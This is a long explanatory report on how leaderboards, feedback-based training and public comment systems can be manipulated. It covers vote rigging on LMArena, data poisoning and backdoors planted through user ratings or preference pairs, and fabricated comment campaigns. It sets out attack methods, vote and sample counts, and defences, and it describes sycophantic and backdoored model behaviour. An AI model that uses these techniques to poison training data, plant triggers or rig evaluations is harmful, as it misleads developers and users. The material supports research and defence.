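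Companies advertise high places in the ranking, and journalists and researchers cite them. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that use its evaluations to improve their models. It also sells evaluations to AI developers, so it earns money from the kind of company that it ranks and that has a strong interest in placing well. In December 2025, these sales were running at more than $30 million a year.

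### Recognising a model without its name

Hiding the models' names keeps visitors from voting for a favourite company. It is also the main obstacle to rigging, because a manipulator can't favour a model without knowing which answer it wrote. But a manipulator can identify a model by its characteristic wording.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a team from Google and four universities measured how easily a voter could identify which model wrote an answer. They first asked models who they were. This often revealed the model's family but not the exact version, and the site already threw out votes where an answer mentioned a model's name. They then trained simple software to distinguish one model's answers from those of 21 others by which words appeared and how often. With well-chosen prompts, the software was right more than 95% of the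 time for most models. Using only the length of an answer, it was right 63–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How many false votes it takes

The team then simulated an attack offline, using a record of about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker voted only when one of the two answers seemed to come from the target model, and skipped the other comparisons. Each comparison the attacker requested counts as an interaction, whether or not it voted.

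| Change in the simulated ranking | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth place to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Second place to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth place to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

These models date from 2024 and have all since been superseded, so the figures show the rough scale of an attack, not what one would take today. The number of interactions is so much larger because the site chooses which models to pair, and any one model appeared in only about 1.5% of pairs.

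Because the target appears so rarely, even software that recognises it with 95% accuracy could cast most of its votes by mistake. In 1,000 comparisons, the target would appear about 15 times. If the software mistook another model for it in 5% of the other 985, it would add about 49 mistaken votes. The published vote counts seem to leave them out, so a real attacker might need to cast several times as many votes for the same effect, and might be easier to notice.

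Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a target model's rank even by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Every vote can shift every model's score, so an attacker who recognises all the models can also vote against the target's closest rivals. In an idealised test with 20,000 new votes and the models' names known, this raised the targets by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker acted only in comparisons that included the target. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place.

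Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes are enough to improve a model's rank, which sounds like a tenth of the 3,127 votes in the other study. Most of the difference comes from what the two teams counted and what they were trying to do:

| | Google and university team | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What "votes" means | Only those cast when the target seems to be present | Every comparison, which the other team calls an interaction |
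| Which comparisons the attacker uses | Those with the target | All of them |
| Goal behind the headline figure | Fifth place to first | Any improvement in rank |
| Recognition of models | 95% accurate | Perfect in the main tests |

The fair comparison is therefore between hundreds of interactions and the 10,000 or more that the first method usually needed to gain one place. Min and colleagues' method is more efficient, but their headline figure does not show that a few hundred votes could take a model to the top. Most of their results used 20,000 votes and involved models well down the ranking. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the software had to identify each model, the two versions of their method gained an average of five and three places.

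A few votes can change a close ranking, even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models are at the top. New models' rankings are especially easy to change because they have few votes. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes when it took first place in November 2026. If it was winning about half its comparisons, some 50 extra losses would have erased its four-point lead. That lead was within the margin of error, so a reader who treats near-equal scores as ties would not be misled by such a small attack.

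### Defences since August 2024

The Google and university team told Chatbot Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues contacted it a month later. The site already had bot checks, limits on how fast people could vote and a way to detect suspicious users. After the disclosure it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs.

On 13 October 2024, a third group of researchers sent 100 automated queries to the live site and submitted votes, getting past both reCAPTCHA and an older bot check. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that they voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking. Their test doesn't show whether the site would have discarded the votes later.

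A defence can still work by making an attack expensive. The Google and university team estimated that without any defences an attacker would pay only about $440, nearly all of it to build the recognition software. If the site ignored votes on repeated prompts, the attacker would need new prompts and new software each time, at about $2.20 per interaction. The 206,000 interactions in the team's largest example would cost more than $450,000. This would not deter a developer whose model marks its text with a hidden pattern, because the developer could recognise the model's answers to any prompt. Logins also raise the cost, since an attacker needs many accounts.

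Detecting dishonest votes is harder. The site can look for people whose choices differ from everyone else's, but an attacker can look normal by copying the public ranking whenever the target model is absent. The team suggested publishing slightly false scores, which would expose anyone who copied them but make the ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted past results, but even with their strictest setting, the attacker still gained six or seven places. If one model usually beats another 70% of the time, this filter would also discard the 30% of genuine votes that go the other way.

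In early 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, and no confirmed case of outside rigging appears to have become public since. This is some reassurance, though an attacker who imitates ordinary voters would leave little evidence. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, explains how it samples and lists models but not how it catches dishonest voters. Keeping those details secret may help security. Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data, which lets outsiders check the calculation but not who cast the votes.

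### What developers can do without a single false vote

A developer can also move up the ranking by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of two million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, and that Google had tested 10. Even if every vote is honest, the published score is too high on average, because the best of many results is partly due to luck.

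To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. But the critics' point was that a developer who can choose between two such scores will pick the higher one. Arena's stronger objection was that Singh and colleagues had overstated the size of the effect. They had claimed a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, based on a simulation in which they chose how much the variants differed in quality. (Elsewhere their paper gives about 50 points from 20 variants.) Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes arrive.

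Arena seems to be closer to right about how much luck can raise a score. With a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, and more votes would narrow the margin. A gain of 100 points would require variants that voters actually prefer. Still, 11 points can matter when scores are close. In November 2026, it would have lifted the tenth-placed model to fourth.

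Arena also argued that it is good to help developers find their best model. That is true only if the public gets the version that won the votes. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that Meta acknowledged entering a Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the ranking, and that the ordinary version did much worse.

Access to the site's data is another advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's comparisons, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. Training on such data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. It also denied favouring large companies,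 saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, which had models in the ranking, and Arena depends on developers' cooperation.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and publishes a list of retired models. A developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. But developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Publishing every score seems more important, because readers could then allow for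 the role of luck themselves.

### What votes can reveal about safety

Votes can show that a model is rude, confusing or too quick to refuse harmless requests, but they are poor evidence of whether it is safe. Voters may miss a persuasive error, and someone who wants help with a harmful plan may vote for the model that gives it.

Arena has begun to measure some qualities that votes miss. In 2026 it added a factuality measure that extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them. In March it also published results from BullshitBench, which tests whether models challenge a question's false premise or answer as if it were true. Among more than 80 models, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. A voter who believes the false premise may well prefer a model that accepts it.

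Rare dangers hardly affect the ranking. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. If it had 4,273 votes, as Gemini 4 Carbon did, there is about a two in three chance that no voter would have seen the fault. If one voter did see it and voted against the model, its score would fall by less than a fifth of a point. For safety, the conversations are probably more useful than the votes, because a reviewer who reads that one answer can recognise the danger and report it.

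## Poisoning a model through its users' feedback

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Twitter and let it learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company said that some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Some of the worst posts were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat. Microsoft did not explain the weakness in its apology, so it is unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it was repeating on command.

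Developers now usually collect users' feedback and retrain the model later, which gives them time to inspect the feedback, but false ratings can still get through.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

When someone rates a chatbot's answer, the company can store the prompt, the answer and the rating together. Some companies also show users two answers and ask which is better. The company may combine these records with judgments from paid raters, and can filter them by removing duplicates, excluding suspicious accounts or limiting how many ratings from one person count. Outsiders know little about which filters companies use.

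Developers can then use the ratings in training in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's ratings train a reward model, which scores answers. Constitutional AI works much the same way, but uses a grader model's choices instead of people's ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly to be more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. KTO, a similar method, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

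User feedback is useful because, as OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a person who reads a report about a wrong drug dose can look up the dose before acting, while training has no such check and moves the model toward whatever users rate highly. The change also affects answers to similar prompts that nobody rated. Developers want this because they cannot collect ratings for every possible question, but it also spreads the effect of false ratings. To remove that effect, a developer may have to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the training without the false ratings.

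### An attacker who can only prompt and vote

In most research on poisoning, the attacker has some control over the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a study led from MIT and since revised, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to writing prompts and rating the answers, which any user can do.

Such an attacker can't write the false answer, so the model has to produce it. The attacker uses prompts that make the model give a true answer about half the time and a false one otherwise, then rates the false answers up and the true ones down. The attacker would have nothing to reward if the model never gave the false answer, and little to change if it always did. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, but the researchers did not train it with the ratings.

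The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023 with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of which were poisoned. In one experiment, the poisoned examples described things that do not exist, such as an invented animal. Before the attack, the model chose the false description over the true one in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had added the question of interest to each prompt.

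Another experiment used false financial news, such as an invented fall in the stock market. The rate at which the model chose the false headline rose from 34% to about 81%. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a developer who relied on such tests would not notice the attack.

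### Choosing a falsehood and stating one

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model that guessed at random would pick the false one half the time. A score of 51% means the attack had wiped out the model's preference for the truth, and 65% means it had created a moderate preference for the falsehood.

People also rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked open questions, the attack was much weaker on facts and news, though not on computer code:

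| Subject | False or insecure option chosen in multiple-choice tests | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 51–65%, up from 5% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples; 16% false answers with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 |
| False financial news | About 81%, up from 34% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% of solutions insecure, with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 |

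The insecure code skipped a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this attack worked better than the one about an invented animal because the model could already write such code, and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. Describing the animal required the model to learn something new that contradicted what it would otherwise say. If this explanation is right, feedback from ordinary users is more dangerous when it reinforces a flaw the model already has than when it teaches a new falsehood.

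When the researchers let the attacker write training examples directly, the model did learn the lie and stated it in answer to 93% of open questions. The attacker's limited access was therefore the obstacle, and companies have good reason to keep that access limited.

The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used KTO. With DPO and the same data, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple-choice tests and 5% for open questions, though it is unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. They call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but the effects look much smaller.

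*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between preferring an answer and giving it. Models were trained on preference pairs, 10% of which favored answers expressing a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. This made the models more likely to express this view on new prompts, but the learned preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

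Hillel and colleagues also could not test the filters that commercial services may use. An account that submits 200 ratings of similar prompts should be easy to notice. If a company counted at most five ratings per person on each subject, the attacker would need 40 accounts to have all 200 counted. The study shows that the training methods are vulnerable, but not that one user could change a major chatbot today.

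### Why the number of false examples can matter more than their share

Ten thousand honest examples could not outweigh 100 false ones because the honest examples were about other subjects. In a majority vote, by contrast, a bloc's power depends on its share of the voters.

Suppose that a developer uses DPO to train a model on votes between two answers, A and B. Let p be the probability, according to the model's current scores, that people prefer A. Each vote for A pushes the model toward A with a strength of 1 − p, and each vote for B pushes it the other way with a strength of p. If h honest people vote for A and b dishonest people vote for B, the pushes cancel out when

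h(1 − p) = bp,

which gives p = h / (h + b).

With 90 honest votes and 10 false ones, p settles at 0.9, so the model still favours the honest answer. This calculation ignores all other data and any limit on how far the model may change. But if no honest user has rated an answer on this subject (h = 0), only the model's earlier training opposes the 10 false votes. Another 10,000 honest ratings of answers about recipes and job applications would make little difference. Attackers therefore have the most influence on subjects that few other people ask about.

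Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern at an earlier stage, when a model learns from a vast collection of text. Their attacker could add documents with any content to that collection and aimed to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

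The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked in every size of model with 250, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents supplied about one in every 620,000 word fragments of training data. The trigger did not occur in the clean text, so adding more clean text did not weaken the link between the trigger and the backdoor behaviour.

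This result covers only gibberish, which is easy to measure and fairly harmless, and more complex behaviour might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In smaller experiments, they found the same pattern when they taught an existing chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

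The theoretical study *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculated how many false preference pairs an attacker must add to a dataset, and found that the number depends on how much data is already there. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can be true. The attacker in this study wants to control how the model behaves in general, so honest data counteracts the attack everywhere, whereas a backdoor changes behaviour only in cases that honest data does not cover. A large volume of honest feedback therefore protects a model's general behaviour better than its behaviour on any single obscure topic.

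### Attackers with access to the preference data

A paid rater, a contractor or a hacker might be able to change the preference data itself. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models against an attacker who could edit 3–5% of the preference pairs and write new answers for them.

In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make models mention a brand or a political subject whenever a prompt contained a trigger. On average, mentions rose by 82 percentage points in the most vulnerable model, Qwen-1.5-14b, but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b. The effect could also vary widely within one model. In Llama-3-8b, mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points and mentions of Trump by 86. Larger models were not consistently safer. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is safe because it is large or because it resisted one test.

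PoisonBench reports its results by the share of poisoned data, and the effect grew steeply as that share rose. This is consistent with the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, because the size of each dataset was fixed, so the number and the share rose together.

An attacker who chooses carefully needs to change much less. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked inside a reward model to find which preference pairs had taught it most about safety, then reversed the labels on those pairs. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 out of 102,000, reduced the score of a small reward model on a safety test from 92 to 83. Reversing 5% reduced it to 72. When the researchers reversed randomly chosen labels instead, the safety score stayed between 92 and 93. Careless raters therefore do far less damage than a well-informed saboteur. (These are scores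 for the reward model, and the study did not measure how much more dangerous a chatbot trained with it would become.)

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the mathematics of such reversals for a simplified form of DPO. The calculation with A and B shows the basic idea. Changing a vote from A to B removes a push of 1 − p toward A and adds a push of p toward B. The total change is

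(1 − p) + p = 1,

whatever the model has learned so far. Each reversed label therefore has a fixed effect, and the attacker has to find a set of labels whose effects add up to the desired change. If that change has size G, the number of reversals must be at least

G / (2β),

where β is a training setting that limits how much each label can count. With G = 10 and β = 0.1, for example, the attacker needs at least 50.

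The attacker in this theory knows the whole dataset and how the model represents every answer, which no ordinary user does. Even then, finding the smallest set of labels to reverse is computationally very hard in general, and a suitable set may not exist. In some cases, Yang and colleagues can also prove that no attack with a given number of reversals would succeed. Such a guarantee would be valuable to a defender, but for now it applies to the simplified model, not to a commercial chatbot.

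| Study | What the attacker can do | How much the attacker changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | Write prompts and rate answers | 100 to 5,000 examples | False choices in tests, insecure code |
| Souly and colleagues | Add documents with any content | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger |
| Nika and colleagues | Add any preference pairs, with full knowledge of the system | Depends on the size of the existing dataset | Control of general behaviour, in theory |
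| Fu and colleagues | Edit preference pairs and write new answers | 3–5% of pairs | Planted mentions or worse answers after a trigger |
| Shi and colleagues | Study the whole dataset and reverse chosen labels | 0.5–5% of pairs | A reward model that judges safety badly |
| Yang and colleagues | Reverse labels in a dataset that the attacker knows completely | At least G / (2β) labels | Control of a simplified model, in theory |

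Only the first of these attackers resembles a member of the public. The others better illustrate what could happen if a company bought data from a careless supplier or let an untrustworthy person handle its data.

The damage can also fall on one community. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) added examples to a model's training data that paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic answers. Poisoning 1% of the data made a small model markedly more toxic toward people who wrote in that dialect, while its answers to standard English changed comparatively little. A company that tested the model only in standard English could miss the problem, and companies are often slow to act on reports from the users who would notice it.

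### Defences that researchers have tested

The simplest defence is to collect more feedback from honest users, but this does little if their feedback is about different subjects from the poisoned feedback. Training on clean data after the attack worked somewhat better for Souly and colleagues, who had trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The clean training slowly weakened this behaviour. How quickly it weakened varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, and they could not explain the pattern.

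A developer could also use a training method that allows for mistakes in the data. Fu and colleagues tested several such methods on one model, Llama-2-7b, against an attack meant to make its answers worse after a trigger. They measured the damage by how far a reward model's score dropped.

| Training method | Average damage from the attack |
|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 |
| rDPO, designed for data with wrong labels | 28.6 |
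| IPO, designed to avoid fitting the data too closely | 22.7 |

The method meant to handle wrong labels barely helped. It is designed for random errors, and the attacker's errors all point in the same direction. IPO reduced the damage by about a quarter, but under IPO the poisoned model's answers to prompts without the trigger differed more from a clean model's.

Blocking a known trigger is unreliable too. Fu and colleagues trained models to give unhelpful answers when a prompt stated that the year was 2024 or 2025. In Llama-3-8b, the helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for those years. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), though neither year appeared in the training data. A filter for 2024 and 2025 would have missed these later years.

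Shi and colleagues tested a more selective filter. They used their method of inspecting the reward model to remove the preference pairs that seemed to contribute least to safety, or to work against it. Removing 4% of the pairs raised the small model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, while removing the same number at random raised it to 93.0. But they tested the filter on data that nobody had poisoned, and poisoned data might also compromise the reward model that guides the filter.

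The gains were also smaller when Shi and colleagues removed 6–10% of the pairs. They think the filter had begun to discard rare but informative cases, which is a risk with any filter that removes unusual ratings.

A company could defend against the attack that uses only prompts and votes by excluding ratings of answers that the prompt itself dictated. Such ratings are little help in judging how well the model answers real questions, so honest users would lose almost nothing. Hillel and colleagues call for better cleaning of feedback but do not report testing such a filter. It would have to recognise many wordings, since their attack worked at least as well when they varied the prompts. Other proposals change how training combines different raters' views, for instance by using medians.

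### When honest feedback misleads

All these defences are designed to detect false feedback, so they would not have prevented the best-known failure of feedback training, the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. That failure happened without an attack, because users had sincerely given a thumbs-up to answers they liked.

OpenAI had introduced a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

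An invented example shows how a modest change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose that a user describes a bad business plan and the model can give either of two answers:

| Answer | Score from the main reward signal | Score from users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Flattery | 0.50 | 0.95 |

If users' ratings count for 40% of the total, honest criticism scores 0.72 and flattery 0.68. Raising that share to 50% puts flattery ahead, 0.725 to 0.70. Training then rewards flattery instead of honest criticism, even though no user has changed their mind or rated dishonestly. Collecting ten times as many ratings would only give a more precise measure of how much people like flattery.

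OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. It judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by users' choices between answers and by how much people used the model. Because the ratings were used in both training and testing, a model that had learned to please raters was likely to pass. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, some of the company's testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the good results with users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

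How much the ratings were to blame is uncertain. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that people soon tire of. It may not help someone who stays happy with a chatbot that keeps confirming a delusion, so developers also need tests of accuracy and safety that don't depend on whether users are pleased.

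### Users who openly coordinate their data

People can also openly work together to change a system through the data they give it, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. In the #DeclineNow campaign, for example, couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash urged one another to refuse badly paid orders so that the company's algorithm would have to offer more.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out a theory of such campaigns in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). In one strategy, members of a group add the same unusual signal to their data and pair it with the outcome they want, so that the system learns to connect the two. Suppose that the group makes up a share α of all the people whose data the system learns from, and that a share ξ of everyone else's data contains the signal by chance. Even if all of those other cases point to a different outcome,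 the group's cases outnumber them when

α > (1 − α)ξ.

If the signal appears by chance in the data of one person in 1,000, about 100 people out of 100,000 are enough. Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on a system that identified skills from tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs and found that very small groups could steer it.

Poisoning works for the same reason. A small group succeeds because it acts where nobody else's data contradicts it, and the training process cannot distinguish a campaign for fair pay from an attempt to spread false news. Only the second is deceptive, because people who spread false news through their ratings endorse answers they know to be wrong, whereas couriers who refuse an order really do not want it at that price.

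Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures in ways people can hardly see, so that an image generator trained on them without permission learns the wrong things. Its makers say openly that it poisons models, but it works only if the developer does not notice which pictures have been altered. Whether this is legitimate depends largely on whether the developer had any right to use the pictures, which cannot be determined from the data.

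An honest campaign can still make a model worse for other people. Supporters of a diet might sincerely give high ratings to answers that recommend it, even to people it would harm. A company that knows of a campaign can keep the campaign's ratings out of automatic training until someone has read the campaigners' reasons and checked their claims. If the claims are right, the company can correct the model for everyone without the campaigners having to outvote other users. This only works if the company replies to the campaigners, because those who were open about their aims will otherwise have a reason to hide them next time.

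## False crowds: fabricated comments, reports and survey respondents

A person can read comments and fault reports before anyone acts on them, a protection that ratings used in training lack. But this protection works only while readers have enough time. A language model can write a plausible complaint in seconds, while checking whether it is true often takes as long as before.

### Cheap to write, slow to check

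A false report used to take some effort to write, and readers could often dismiss a careless one at a glance. AI has weakened both obstacles.

Take an invented example. An AI developer employs one person to check fault reports. A check takes her 24 minutes on average, so she can complete 20 in an eight-hour day. Ten genuine reports arrive daily. In the simplest model of a queue, where reports arrive at random and the time per check varies widely, the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its check is

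1 / (c − g − f) working days,

where c is the number of checks she can complete in a day, g the number of genuine reports arriving and f the number of false ones.

| False reports per day | Average time until a report has been checked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 9 | One working day |
| 20 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 10 reports a day |

The delay rises steeply well before she is overwhelmed. Going from five false reports a day to nine makes everyone wait five times as long. With 20 false reports a day, about 300 reports are waiting after 30 working days, and a new report of a dangerous answer then waits 15 working days.

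Her workload depends largely on how convincing the false reports are. If she could recognise each one in two minutes, 20 would take her 40 minutes a day and she would keep up easily. If each needed a full check, they would take eight hours, although the sender might have spent only a few cents on the text.

The gap is smaller for some kinds of report. If a report includes the exact prompt that caused a fault, a program can check it by rerunning the prompt many times. A resident's account of losing a benefit after following a chatbot's advice can't be checked this way.

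Public bodies also have deadlines. At a hearing on a Californian bill about AI and public participation, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, asked colleagues to imagine a town of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting, according to a CalMatters transcript. Reading 20,000 comments at one minute each would take one official about 42 working days, without checking any of them.

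### Security reports that waste maintainers' time

Open-source software projects, which are maintained by volunteers or small teams, already receive fabricated reports. Many of these projects invite anyone to report security flaws, and curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay for valid reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only about one report in 20 during 2025 described a real vulnerability, and he complained of a stream of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. He said that a report typically occupied three or four people for half an hour or more. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 person-hours for each real vulnerability it confirmed. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

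Many of the senders probably hoped for a reward and did not mean to harm curl, but their reports affected the queue as deliberate sabotage would have. AI was not the whole problem, because in 2025 curl also fixed dozens of faults from a list that one researcher had compiled with AI tools. He had examined the results before sending them, which spared the maintainers part of the work of checking.

### The Southern California air-quality rules

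A well-documented case of suspected false comments concerns air pollution, not AI. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, spent nearly two years preparing two rules to encourage a switch from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Electric heat pumps were to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid a fee for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

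Before the board voted in June 2025, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and returned them to a committee.

In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

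District staff had noticed oddities. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, adds that several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. (A shared address is weak evidence by itself, since a campaign platform may send messages on behalf of people who have agreed to it.)

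The district contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people, who all said they had not sent the emails, according to a Fast Company article reposted by QOSHE as *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026).

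CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not used AI to write the letters in this campaign, though it offered such tools to other clients. He suggested that the people who denied writing might have forgotten. The company also denies sending any email without consent. Clevinger had earlier said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, which would mean about one in 25 agreed to send a message. He cited confidentiality agreements when asked how the company had found these people and produced the comments.

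### What remains unproven

Three denials among five replies do not show that 60% of the emails were false. Even if the five people were a random sample of the senders, the true share could be from about 15% to 95%. They may also be unrepresentative, because someone who discovers a forged email has more reason to reply than someone who sent a real one. If the three are right and the other 169 people all agreed to their emails, the share would be 1.7%, or about 350 emails in 20,000. That would still be a serious abuse, but very different from fabricating all of them. The district said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion.

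Nobody has publicly established that AI wrote the emails either. The newspaper's headline called CiviClick an AI-powered platform, which describes the product, not how these emails were written. Later accounts dropped the distinction. Associations of Californian local governments told legislators that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the emails and that "many" of the people contacted had disowned them, when three had. Mary Nichols, a former head of the state's air regulator, stated as fact in a Los Angeles Times opinion article that organisations had used real people's identities without consent, while calling for an investigation into how they got those identities.

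The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and two members changing sides would have reversed the result. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but this was in a sponsored article, and he had a commercial reason to claim success. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. One board member publicly objected to the cost for households. The Legal Planet post *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) also mentions hours of live testimony.

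Advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation by mid-March 2026. Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people disowned emails sent in their names to the local air regulator through another platform, Speak4. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them.

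Consultations on AI have the same weakness because they also accept written comments from strangers and rarely check who sent them. GAO, the American government's audit office, notes that federal law does not require commenters to identify themselves. A campaign as large as the one in California would have outnumbered the 326 submissions to the American consultation on downloadable AI models by about 60 to one. AI companies also have as much reason as gas suppliers to want a rule weakened.

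### How one comment became a million

Faking a crowd may not require writing any comments. Until September 2026, one person could add almost a million comments to an official total by typing a number.

The American government collects comments on many proposed rules at regulations.gov. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could say that it contained the views of up to 999,999 people or organisations, and the website added that number to the total of comments received. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes a test that Abigail Haddad and Chris Marcum ran in July on a proposal about wilderness land. The total was 310 when they submitted one comment and claimed that it represented 999,999 entities. By the next day, the total had passed one million.

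Haddad and Marcum had become suspicious of the comment total for another proposal, which would give political appointees more power over federal research grants. News organisations had reported about half a million comments, and McKenzie (2026), writing for the American Institute of Physics, gave the website's exact figure of 496,769. They thought the true number was probably close to the roughly 50,000 comments already posted in July, but the agency eventually posted about 165,000, so their first correction was too low.

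The website's operator removed the question from the form on 4 September and rewrote the description of the total on 10 September, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). The operator did not correct the old totals.

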